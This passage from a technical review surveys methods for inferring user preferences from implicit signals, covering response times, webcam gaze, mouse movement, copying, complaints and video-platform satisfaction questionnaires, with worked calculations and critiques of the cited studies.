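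[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] · [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)]

The 1 in each denominator is exp(0), the anchor's term. Strengths of 1.7 and 0.5 give the ranking a probability of 42%, and swapping them lowers it to 17%. Training therefore widens the reward gap for the quicker answer. A strength is positive only if the model gives the person's chosen option the higher reward, so the formula also trains the model on the direction of each preference. For a group with one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so answers without a recorded time can stay in the dataset.

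Kaufmann and colleagues tested the grouping on simulated annotators who worked at very different speeds. With 50 comparisons generated by the drift-diffusion model, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, against 76.3% for Bradley–Terry, which ignores response times. When ResponseRank ranked everyone's times together, its accuracy fell to 69.9%.

### People whose preferences differ

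Most reward models pool answers from many people, and choices alone can then favour the wrong option. Suppose a = 1 for everyone, three-quarters of people slightly prefer A (v = 0.5) and the rest strongly prefer B (v = −3). The average drift is −0.375, so B is better on average. But people choose A 55% of the time, and collecting more choices won't change that. Response times do reflect the difference in preference strength, because choices of A take 0.92 on average and choices of B take 0.60.

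Echenique, Fallah and colleagues derive a weight for each answer that recovers the average drift, even if each person answers only once and anonymously (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2026). With a barrier of 1, a choice made after 0.2 units of time gets a weight of 4.0, one made after 0.8 gets 0.33, and one made after 1.5 gets 0.02. Their method estimates the barrier from the same response times.

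However, this approach assumes that everyone has the same barrier. A hasty person and a cautious one may care equally, but the hasty person answers faster and so has more influence on the average. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. ResponseRank avoids this problem by ranking response times only within each annotator's own answers, so it cannot use them to tell whose preference is stronger.

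In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without retraining. They prove that a simplified transformer given only choices can remain wrong about an unfamiliar person however many examples it is given. The averages it calculates depend on preferences through the curved tanh function, so a correction learned for one group of people may not suit another. When response times are included, the ratio of choice to response time is proportional to the reward difference, so one correction works for everyone. The proof averages each answer over many people with identical preferences, which a real system could only approximate.

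### How many labels the times saved

Most of these experiments measured accuracy with a fixed amount of data, so they give few direct figures for labels saved.

| Method | Source of the choices | Times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Models fitted to people in three datasets | Simulated | Fewer wrong favourites in the same answering time |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated | Lower reward error from the same number of pairs |
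| Kaufmann and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated | Matched Bradley–Terry with 17% to 39% fewer labels |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | 227 crowdworkers judging chatbot answers | Real | No useful gain |
| Sun and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated | Accuracy on unfamiliar people rose from 69.4% to 87.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | 42 people choosing between food gambles | Real | Accuracy on unfamiliar people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% |
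| Echenique and colleagues | 98 people choosing between money now and later | Real | Slightly closer to the average preference |

The food experiment gives the best evidence that real response times reduce the number of example choices the model needs. After eight example choices with response times, the model correctly predicted 66.7% of an unfamiliar group's choices, compared with 63.1% after 16 choices without them. In the simulation, adding response times reduced accuracy on familiar kinds of people from 92.5% to 90.5%.

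In the money experiment, the average preference direction estimated from choices alone was already within about 6.5 degrees of the target, which left little room for improvement. Adding response times reduced the error to about 3.6 degrees. The target came from fitting a choice-only model to each participant, so it isn't an independent measure of what people wanted.

Only the crowdworker experiment used real response times to train a language reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the answers by annotator and text length, but the times still did not help. This may be because the recorded time also covered other work: annotators rated the strength of each preference, judged several categories and wrote justifications. The benefit of response times for chatbot answers therefore remains unproven.

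ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry on a reward-model benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs from this dataset, but it measured strength by agreement between annotators. This requires several people to judge the same pair, four in this case. Labelling 70% of the pairs four times each takes 2.8 times as many labels as labelling every pair once, so this result does not show a saving in human effort.

Timing the choice separately would be a simple improvement. An interface could start timing when the person says they have finished reading and stop when they choose, before any further questions. Echenique and colleagues note that standard language-model preference datasets do not yet include response times.

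### What a slow answer adds to a trigger

Response times can help a learner tell a near tie from a pair it knows too little about, which a choice alone barely does. Suppose a learner considers two possibilities equally likely, a strong preference for A (v = 2) and an exact tie (v = 0), and the person chooses A. With a = 1, the drift-diffusion model multiplies the odds of a strong preference by exp(2 − 2t), where t is the decision time:

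| What the learner observes | Probability of a strong preference for A |
|---|---|
| A chosen, time not recorded | 66% |
| A chosen after 0.3 | 80% |
| A chosen after 1.5 | 27% |

After the slow answer, the learner can reasonably treat the pair as a near tie. Asking the same person again would add little, and a wrong choice between the two options would hardly matter to them. Ji and colleagues' score-gap trigger would still request a label for such a pair. A trigger that used response times could mark the pair as close and ask about another pair instead. Skipping near ties would also save more time than skipping the same number of easier questions, since a tie takes three times as long to answer as a pair with v = 3.

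When one person answers slowly, others may still have strong preferences about the same pair. The delay may also come from a long text or an interruption, in which case the learner would drop a question it still needed to ask.

Fast answers can mislead a trigger more seriously. Suppose someone clicks through the questions carelessly, with a barrier of 0.3 and a slight preference of v = 0.5. They choose their preferred option only 57% of the time, and their average response time is just 0.09. After one such click, a learner that assumes a barrier of 1 would put the probability of a strong preference at 86%. It would then wrongly stop asking, as in the pizza example. Occasionally repeating a question would expose the problem, because someone with a strong preference almost always gives the same answer twice, while this person would contradict themselves about half the time.

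## Mouse movement, gaze and clicks as evidence about chatbot answers

Response times can be measured only when users make an explicit choice, and most chatbot users never do. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which roughly 4% contained any feedback, some of it as vague as "wrong". But users who give no feedback still read and scroll, and some copy the answer into a document. Several studies have tested how well such behaviour shows which answers people prefer. None of them used uncertainty to decide when to ask the user a question, but their results suggest where a question would be most useful.

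### From predicted gaze to recorded gaze

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) describes an early reward model that used predicted gaze, with no recorded behaviour from the people whose preferences it predicted. Existing models estimated how long a reader would look at each word of a chatbot answer, and the reward model received these estimates along with the text. With one version of Llama 3, accuracy at picking the better of two answers rose from 65.9% to 70.2% on one dataset and from 54.7% to 62.3% on another.

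The predicted gaze depends only on the text, so two people with opposite tastes would get identical predictions for the same answer. It may help a reward model process the answer, but it contains no evidence about whether a particular user liked the answer. It is practical because it can be calculated for any new answer without a reader.

Later studies recorded real gaze. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory eye tracker on 24 people who read two chatbot answers in turn and then chose one. Reading patterns differed between the preferred and rejected answers. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) showed 30 people pairs of AI-generated images side by side and recorded 1,800 choices. The last image a person looked at before pressing a key predicted 76% of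 choices, but by then the person was about to answer. Gaze over the whole trial, excluding that last look, predicted 68%.

### Recording readers through a webcam

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded these signals outside the laboratory. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 tasks from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In each task, a worker picked a Wikipedia topic, asked at least three questions about it and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. In 695 tasks, two chatbots' answers appeared side by side and the worker chose the better one. In the other 641, the worker saw one answer at a time, rated it and compared it with the previous one.

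The website estimated gaze from the worker's webcam after a calibration step. About every 0.1 seconds, it recorded gaze and mouse positions, including which character of an answer they had reached. Chang and colleagues turned these recordings into more than 100 features, such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point reached in it. People tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to read more of each one.

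A random forest then predicted each choice from these features and from the lengths of the question and answers. A random forest combines many small decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The table compares it with models that saw only the text:

| Model | Information used | Accuracy on side-by-side choices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extra training | Text | 53.0% |
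| ModernBERT, a small language model | Text | 55.5% |
| Random forest | All features | 60.7% |
| Random forest | 50 selected features | 64.2% |
| Random forest | Selected features without gaze | 62.7% |
| Random forest | Selected features without mouse | 60.9% |

The text models did little better than guessing, probably because all the chatbots gave competent answers on topics the workers didn't know well. Behaviour therefore added information the text models did not capture.

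Removing the mouse data lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, while removing gaze lowered it by 1.5. The difference between the two reduced models is only about 12 of the 695 choices, so the ranking of mouse above gaze is tentative. A plausible explanation for it is that long answers overflowed their text boxes, so workers had to move the mouse over an answer to scroll through it. With short answers, mouse and gaze positions were only weakly correlated, and the forest relied more on gaze. Mouse data might be much less informative on a page where both answers scroll together, and most phones have no mouse.

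### Why 64% is probably too high

Chang and colleagues selected the 50 features by training a forest on all the data and keeping those with the highest weights. They then measured accuracy by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest. They had therefore already used the test choices to select the features.

Suppose 100 features are pure noise, and each points to one of the two answers at random. Over 695 choices, the best of them would match the workers' preferences about 55% of the time by chance. If someone picked that feature using all the data, it would do similarly well on the test portions but be useless on new data.

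The 60.7% accuracy with all features does not have this problem. Some of the further gain may be real, because discarding useless features can help a forest, but the experiment can't show how much. Selecting the features separately within each training portion would make it possible to measure the real gain.

The accuracy may also depend on a few people, since 27 workers did 80% of the tasks. Chang and colleagues describe ordinary cross-validation, which allows one person's tasks to appear in both the training and test data. The forest could then learn the habits of the most active workers and do worse on new people. Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided this by testing their classifier only on people it had not been trained on.

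The workers also knew they had to judge every answer, which may have changed how they read. Ordinary chatbot users usually see a single answer and don't have to judge it. The forest explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' ratings of single answers. It was 63% accurate at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, but the two answers responded to different questions.

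### From better predictions to better answers

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Each model first learned to imitate the collected chatbot answers, then was trained with a form of DPO to favour the answers the reward model ranked higher. GPT-4.1 mini scored each model's answers to 300 questions, from before and after DPO, on a scale from 1 to 10.

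| Source of the preference labels | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 0.11 |
| Text-only reward model | 0.12 |
| Forest with mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| Forest with mouse but no gaze | 0.35 |
| Forest with gaze but no mouse | 0.11 |

Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05. The main reported improvement, from 0.12 to 0.35, comes from the forest without gaze data. The forest with both signals predicted choices most accurately, but its gain of 0.19 is not clearly different from the text-only result. Chang and colleagues suspect that this forest overfitted the noise in the gaze data.

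The workers' own choices helped surprisingly little, given that every forest was trained on those choices and reproduced fewer than two-thirds of them. The predicted labels came with confidence levels, and the training method gave more weight to the confident ones. The workers' choices had none, so the researchers used standard DPO for them. Because the comparison changes both the source of the labels and the training method, it doesn't show that mouse movement is better evidence than a deliberate answer.

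A small human study gives some support. Workers compared one model's answers to 30 questions before and after DPO. They preferred the later answers by 50% to 37% when DPO used labels from the mouse-and-gaze forest, but preferred the earlier ones by 48% to 29% when it used text-only labels. The study did not test the version that gained 0.35.

A larger obstacle is that the forest cannot score an answer until someone has read it, and reinforcement learning generates many new answers that nobody has read. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem for one round of training by labelling answers that workers had already seen, but another round would require more readers. A designer could train a text-only reward model on the forest's labels, much as one brain-signal system replaced its human viewers with a learned reward function. The text-only model could score new answers, but it would also learn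 the forest's mistakes.

### What a missing copy could mean

Copying is easier to record than gaze, but a missing copy doesn't always mean dislike. ImplicitRM, the correction by Wang and colleagues mentioned at the start, uses one network to estimate r, the chance that a user likes an answer, and another to estimate t, the chance that the user is in a position to copy something. The network for r serves as the reward model. Every answer belongs to one of four groups, which the log only partly reveals:

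| User likes the answer | User is in a position to copy | What the log shows | Probability of this group if there is no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Copy | 0 |
| No | Yes | No copy | (1 − r)t / (1 − rt) |
| Yes | No | No copy | r(1 − t) / (1 − rt) |
| No | No | No copy | (1 − r)(1 − t) / (1 − rt) |

The likelihood of the whole log is the product of rt for every copied answer and 1 − rt for every uncopied one. Training alternates between calculating the group probabilities from the current estimates and updating both networks as if those probabilities were correct. An uncopied answer therefore counts as partly liked and partly disliked.

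In the earlier example, users like 80% of both factual and conversational answers, but copy 50% of the factual answers they like and 5% of the conversational ones. If a user doesn't copy a factual answer, the chance that they liked it is still 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6, or 67%. For a conversational answer, the chance is 0.8 × 0.95 / 0.96, or 79%. Adding the copied answers gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.67 for factual answers and 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.79 for conversational ones. Both come to 80%, so the difference in copying no longer distorts the reward.

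Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased, meaning that if the group probabilities are correct, the training loss equals, on average, the loss that the true preferences would give.

However, the log alone cannot ensure that the probabilities are correct, because the likelihood depends only on the product of r and t. In the example, users copy 4% of conversational answers, which fits an r of 0.8 and a t of 0.05 just as well as an r of 0.04 and a t of 1. Under the first explanation, users liked 79% of the uncopied answers, and under the second they liked none. A larger log would measure the 4% more precisely without showing which explanation is right. The networks' design or starting values may favour one of them, but for reasons unrelated to what users want.

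The method also assumes that, for any given answer, whether a user is in a position to copy it is independent of whether they like it, and that every copy signals approval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misclicks break the second assumption. Copying a dubious claim to check it elsewhere also breaks it.

### Simulated copies

To simulate copying, Wang and colleagues converted the ratings in three datasets to "liked" or "disliked" and hid some of the likes. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained, where 1 is perfect:

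| Dataset | Every uncopied answer treated as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on this measure in all three cases, although older methods also achieved most of its improvement over the naive approach. This improvement was largest when few likes were visible. On UltraFeedback, it was about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers were copied and 0.10 when 90% were.

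The simulation is a better test of missing negatives than of selection bias. Wang and colleagues describe hiding likes at random, so every liked answer had the same chance of producing a copy, whatever its type.

They also trained language models against the resulting reward models. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, 93% of one model's responses were safe with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% with the naive approach. The labels for this experiment came from ratings of how harmful an answer was, so "liked" effectively meant "harmless". People may well copy harmful answers, so this result is weak evidence of what a model would learn from real copying data.

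### Complaints in the next message

A user who doesn't copy an answer may explain why in the next message. This feedback contains more information than a click, but Liu and colleagues got mixed results from training on it and identified several sources of noise. The first is error in detecting the feedback. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and asked GPT-4o mini to find the messages that contained feedback. It found only 36% of them, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

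Praise can also be misleading. Some users praised a chatbot for complying with a harmful request, so a learner that rewarded every praised answer would encourage unsafe behaviour. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model write new answers, either from the original question alone or from the question and the complaint, and trained smaller models on those answers.

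Using complaints from the WildChat collection raised the score of one of these models, Vicuna 7B, on short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. But it lowered the model's score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed questions, from 28.0 to 23.4. One explanation the researchers offer is that complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow detailed instructions less closely.

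Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that much of the apparent noise comes from the evaluation. They planted errors in good answers and asked two language models to revise them, with or without a simulated complaint that explained the problem. The complaint raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. But when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, an AI judge preferred that revision in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

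With real complaints, the share of revisions that addressed the problem rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. This evidence is weaker because a model that has read a complaint is more likely to address it, even if the user was wrong. Human checks also agreed with the automatic assessment only modestly more often than chance.

The experiments involved revising answers, not training models, so they don't overturn the poor WildBench result. But some of the drop could be judging error, because an AI judge scored the benchmark. Chang and colleagues' gains also depend on an AI judge.

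Even an accurate complaint may not apply to other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort real complaints and found that only 48% called for a change that would suit everyone who asked the same question. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. This complaint is useful for training a reward model for that user, but it could lead a shared reward model to favour vegan recipes for everyone.

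### Where a question would help

Explicit questions would be especially valuable for silent users, because the answers could help distinguish between the two explanations of the 4% copy rate. Suppose the system asks ten randomly chosen users who did not copy a conversational answer whether they liked it. About eight would say yes under the first explanation, and none would under the second. If the people who reply are typical of those who don't, ten answers could be enough to tell which explanation is right, which even a million log entries could not do.

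An ensemble might not trigger these questions, since all its members could learn the same explanation. A designer could instead reserve a few questions for each type of answer that users rarely copy. The wording and layout of a feedback request also matter. Sharma and colleagues had 20 people complete tasks with ChatGPT and with a version that added six aids for giving feedback. Participants gave more and better feedback with the aids.

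Conflicting cues are another good reason to ask the user a question. Suppose mouse movement points to the preferred answer 63% of the time and gaze does so 61% of the time, roughly as in IFLLM. Assuming the two signals are independent, they have a 73% chance of being right when they agree. When they disagree, the answer favoured by the mouse has only a 52% chance of being preferred, so a question would be much more informative. But scrolling through long answers makes the two signals correlated, so their agreement adds less evidence than this calculation assumes.

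Gaze can also indicate whether the person has a clear preference to report. In the image study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, people who were less sure of their choice looked back and forth between the two images more often. The number of switches separated high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common category. If someone keeps switching, their answer may be close to random, and the learner would gain little by asking. Asking is more useful when the learner's cues conflict but the person seems decided.

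Unusual readers need a different kind of question. Chang and colleagues found that some workers read steadily to the end, some went back over earlier parts and some barely read at all. A person who skims good answers and puzzles over bad ones would reverse the usual link between reading time and preference. The forest could then make wrong predictions about that person's preferences with high confidence, so uncertainty would not trigger a question.

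A few scheduled questions for each new user would reveal this, as in the calibration phase that Ghosal and colleagues used to fit β. Suppose the forest is right 64% of the time for typical readers but only 40% of the time for an unusual one. Starting from even odds, an assistant would need about 20 explicit answers, on average, to reach ten-to-one odds about which kind of reader a user is. That is too many for one conversation, but the assistant could spread the questions over several weeks and give reading behaviour little weight until it had the answers.

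## Questionnaires and viewing behaviour on video platforms

Video platforms already ask occasional questions on a large scale. A recommendation system chooses which videos each user sees and learns mostly from behaviour such as watch time, likes and skips. Several platforms also ask a small share of viewers how they felt about a video, and train the system on the answers too. None of the platforms described here is known to use the model's uncertainty to decide whom to ask.

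### Why watch time and satisfaction differ

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two qualities: its lasting value to a user and its immediate pull, or temptation. People choose what to watch by one weighted average of the two and rate it afterwards by another:

choice score = λ_C · value + (1 − λ_C) · temptation

rating score = λ_F · value + (1 − λ_F) · temptation

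The model assumes that λ_F is larger than λ_C, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. Suppose λ_C is 0.3 and λ_F is 0.8:

| | Value | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Street fight | 3 | 9 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

The person watches the fight but would rate the documentary higher. A system trained only on viewing would recommend more fights.

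Ranking videos by value alone would not work either, because people may never watch the videos ranked highest. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. A platform therefore needs viewing behaviour to predict what people will watch, and questionnaire answers to predict whether they will be glad they did. Anwar and colleagues say their model is better suited to services where people pick from a menu than to social feeds, where people consume each item almost instantly.

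Watch time also depends on things unrelated to satisfaction. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that the time people spend on a web page varies with its topic, length and readability. It also cites a study in which news readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports on the company's earlier rules for inferring interests on Facebook's short-video service. Judging by survey answers, 48.3% of the videos those rules identified as matching someone's interests did match.

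### One questionnaire for every 200 views

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system developed at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears at the bottom of the screen during playback, and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". It appears only after the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that they have seen enough to judge.

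The platform shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and viewers respond to fewer than 2% of these questionnaires. A million views produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers. The paper does not explain how the system picks the 0.5% from the views that qualify. The viewing requirement also excludes people who swipe away at once, and they are probably among the least satisfied.

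The questionnaire answers are so few that the behavioural data would outweigh them in ordinary training on both. EASQ therefore gives the answers their own small set of parameters using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a large matrix of weights by adding the product of two much smaller matrices. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, while a 1,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 1,000 matrix have 16,000 in total.

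The large network and this small adapter both process the features of the user and the video. Two paths then combine their outputs, but each path can change only one of them during training:

| Path | Learns from | Can change | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Viewing behaviour | The large network | The score that ranks videos |
| Satisfaction | Questionnaire answers | The adapter | A satisfaction score |

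Both paths train on pairs of videos with the Bradley–Terry penalty. Viewing behaviour determines which video counts as better in the main path, and questionnaire answers determine this in the satisfaction path. The main path can use what the adapter has learned, but the large volume of behavioural data cannot overwrite it.

A third penalty transfers the answers into the main score. It adapts DPO, which normally compares a model with a frozen copy of itself from before preference training. A platform's model updates continuously, so a frozen copy would soon be out of date, and EASQ uses the satisfaction path instead:

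penalty = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 · (m − s))))

Here m is the gap between the main path's log scores for a satisfying and an unsatisfying video, and s is the same gap in the satisfaction path. Training pushes m up, and does so more strongly when m is below s, but a factor of only 0.1 keeps the difference small. The push is proportional to 0.55 when m is 0 and s is 2, and to 0.45 when the values are reversed. The third penalty therefore acts much like training the main path directly on the questionnaire pairs.

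### Offline and live results

Li and colleagues first tested EASQ on past data from two parts of the platform. The table shows how often the top-ranked video was one the user had preferred in the questionnaires:

| Method | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Answers added to ordinary training | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Imputation network | 44.6% | 44.9% |
| SAQRec, another imputation method | 46.9% | 48.1% |
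| EASQ | 47.7% | 51.1% |

EASQ did best in both settings, but the paper does not give the size of the test set. In the first setting, every hit rate reported for two of the older methods is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests a very small sample. If so, a lead of one percentage point would mean little.

The live test is stronger evidence. For seven days, the researchers compared EASQ with the existing system on 5.1% of the platform's main traffic. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one setting and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

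These gains are small, but they affect a very large number of views. The test did not include the imputation methods, so it shows that adding EASQ helped but does not show that separate paths are the best way to use the answers. Watch time also rose, and the main path still learns from viewing behaviour, so the test does not show what would happen if a large gain in satisfaction required people to watch less.

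### Predicting the answers nobody gave

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers used imputation, which means filling in missing data with predictions, on a large commercial recommendation platform. The platform surveys all users at the same rate, asking them to give a rating from 1 to 5 to an item in their recent history, and about 2% respond. More than two million responses showed that people who had finished the same proportion of an item could differ widely in satisfaction.

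A satisfaction model learns from the responses to predict the chance that someone would give an item a 4 or 5. Its inputs are the item, its creator, the time spent on it and a summary of the user's earlier behaviour. The system then makes this prediction for every item people consumed, and uses it in the reward that trains the recommendation policy:

reward = engagement × predicted chance of satisfaction

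The reward is zero unless the predicted chance of satisfaction is above 75%. Suppose one video holds someone for 10 minutes with a 90% chance of satisfaction, and another holds them for 20 minutes with a 60% chance. Multiplying minutes by chance gives rewards of 9 and 12, so the video less likely to satisfy gets the higher reward. With the cut-off, the rewards are 9 and 0. Of the two versions, only the one with the cut-off significantly increased satisfying engagement in live tests.

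Over a month, five-star ratings rose by 0.48% and one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%. Dislikes fell by 1.11%, although the satisfaction model had not used them. These results matter more than the main reported gain, a 0.23% rise in "satisfied engagement", because the satisfaction part of that measure came from a second prediction model.

*USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage version at TikTok, where fewer than one video view in 10,000 has a survey label. A teacher model predicts survey answers partly from viewers' reactions, such as liking or reporting the video. It labels the views that have no survey answer, and a student model learns from those labels to make predictions before a video is shown, when there are no reactions to use. In a live test, this reduced dislikes by 2.27% and reports by 1.47%.

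The student is not trained on labels in the middle of the range, where the teacher's predictions are uncertain. An uncertainty trigger would instead make these views candidates for a questionnaire. Discarding the labels keeps bad ones out of training, but leaves the student with less evidence about the views that are hardest to predict.

Meta uses a simpler design, in which a small model takes the main system's existing predictions as inputs and learns from survey answers. It raised accuracy at identifying videos that matched people's interests from 59.5% to 71.5%. In live tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) extends this combination of evidence beyond video, using interaction logs and explicit scores to study satisfaction with AI-written search overviews.

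Even a few survey answers seem to be useful. In *Surveys Without Questions*, Sinha, Jain and colleagues (2020) inferred shoppers' satisfaction from their clicks without training on survey data. Their method estimated how close each click brought someone to a purchase and treated a rise in that estimate as a good experience. It matched real survey answers 63% to 66% of the time. But the reported precision and recall imply that about 61% of those answers were positive, so guessing "good" every time would have done almost as well.

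### Learning what a reaction means

Interaction-grounded learning (IGL) needs a few reactions whose meaning is clear, but no satisfaction survey. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of tail wagging, which can show excitement in a dog at dinner but outrage in a cat. People may also use the same click or comment in opposite ways, so IGL learns what reactions mean for each type of user.

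Maghakian and colleagues assume that a user can be satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied, and expresses each state in the same way whatever the content. The method first trains a model to guess which item the user saw from their reaction. It treats a reaction as a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction if

P(item | reaction, user) > 2 · P(item | user)

The factor of 2 comes from a further assumption that people are indifferent to more than half of the items they would see at random. Suppose a system shows one of ten items at random, and the user is indifferent to six, likes two and dislikes two. Each item starts with a 10% probability of being the one shown. If the user scrolls past only the six items they are indifferent to, a scroll raises the probability of each of those to 17%, which is below the 20% threshold. If they share only the two they like, a share raises the probability of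 each of those to 50%, which is above the threshold.

This test detects strong reactions but does not distinguish good ones from bad ones. To separate them, the designer chooses a signal that satisfied users never give, such as a dislike. Strong reactions with this signal get a reward of −1/α, where α is the share of bad experiences that produce it, and all other strong reactions get +1. If a quarter of bad experiences lead to a dislike, four bad experiences receive one reward of −4 and three of +1, an average of −0.25. If the dislike were instead given a reward of −1, the average would be +0.5, and the system would learn to show content that people hate.

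On data from an image recommendation service, the three-state method performed about as well as a hand-engineered reward and significantly better than a click-based one. A version without the dissatisfied state increased dislikes by about a third. The researchers did not test the method on video.

They acknowledge that what a reaction means can depend on the content. In their simulation of Facebook news, they used the angry reaction as the definitely negative signal, yet someone may press it out of anger at an injustice that a valuable report describes. An occasional questionnaire could check such assumptions, and a "dissatisfied" answer could serve as the definitely negative signal instead.

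### Who receives the questionnaires

Every questionnaire interrupts someone, so platforms work within a tight feedback budget. They spend it in these ways:

| Platform | Who sees a question |
|---|---|
| Facebook Reels | Viewers in randomly chosen sessions |
| TikTok | Randomly chosen users, at a low frequency |
| Google researchers' platform | All users at the same rate, about a sampled recent item |
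| Kuaishou | Some viewers who have watched for seven seconds or half the video |

The first three use random or uniform selection, and Kuaishou's stated condition concerns viewing time. Researchers have also tried requesting the ratings that a model predicts with the least certainty, and *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) reviews these methods, but the platforms above do not report using them.

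Random selection spends many questions on views the model already predicts well. Targeting would save some of them, but it also distorts the answers. For an invented example, suppose a model is uncertain about 1,000 of 10,000 viewings, and 40% of those viewers are satisfied. It is confident about the other 9,000, and 80% of those viewers are satisfied. The true share is therefore (400 + 7,200) / 10,000, or 76%. The platform surveys 10% of the uncertain group and 1% of the confident group, and everyone replies:

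| Group | Questions | Satisfied answers | Weight per answer | Weighted satisfied | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 100 | 40 | 10 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Confident | 90 | 72 | 100 | 7,200 | 9,000 |
| Both | 190 | 112 | | 7,600 | 10,000 |

The raw average is 112 / 190, or about 59%, because more than half the answers come from a tenth of the viewings. Inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer by the inverse of its chance of being requested, restores the true 76%.

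The weighted estimate is less precise than one from 190 questions sent at random, with a standard error of 3.8 percentage points instead of 3.1. But the platform gets 100 answers about the uncertain group, where the model has most to learn, instead of about 19.

If the platform asked only when the model was unsure, it would find 40% satisfaction and could not correct the figure, because weighting cannot account for viewers who have no chance of being asked. The answers from the confident group also provide the kind of random check suggested earlier for language-model training. If only half of that group were satisfied, about 45 of the 90 answers would be positive instead of the expected 72. A system that asks questions when it is unsure therefore also needs to ask some at random. Kuaishou's viewing requirement creates a similar gap, because weighting its answers cannot show how people felt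 about videos they left immediately.

### When satisfied people reply more often

The example assumed that everyone replies. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found that response rates rose with satisfaction on a platform where about 2% of surveys got a reply. Random selection does not remove this problem. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that even in randomised experiments, non-response bias remains whenever replies are optional.

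Suppose that in the example, satisfied viewers reply to 2% of questionnaires and dissatisfied viewers to 1%. Even after correcting for who was asked, the platform would on average estimate satisfaction at about 86% instead of 76%. Sending more questionnaires would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

The usual remedy for non-response is to weight each answer by the inverse of the probability that the user would reply. Christakopoulou and colleagues train one model to predict who will respond, then use its predictions to weight the answers that train the satisfaction model. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell much more among the users least likely to respond, but rose slightly among those most likely to respond. Yu and colleagues use the same correction at TikTok, and Meta also weights its answers for sampling and non-response.

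The correction is unbiased only if the predicted response rates are accurate, and the platform cannot observe the satisfaction of viewers who did not reply. In the example, a model given only each viewer's group would predict response rates of 1.4% for the uncertain group and 1.8% for the confident one. Weighting by those rates would lower the estimate only from 86.4% to 85.7%, because most of the bias comes from differences within each group. Better information about users would help only to the extent that it predicted both satisfaction and the decision to reply.

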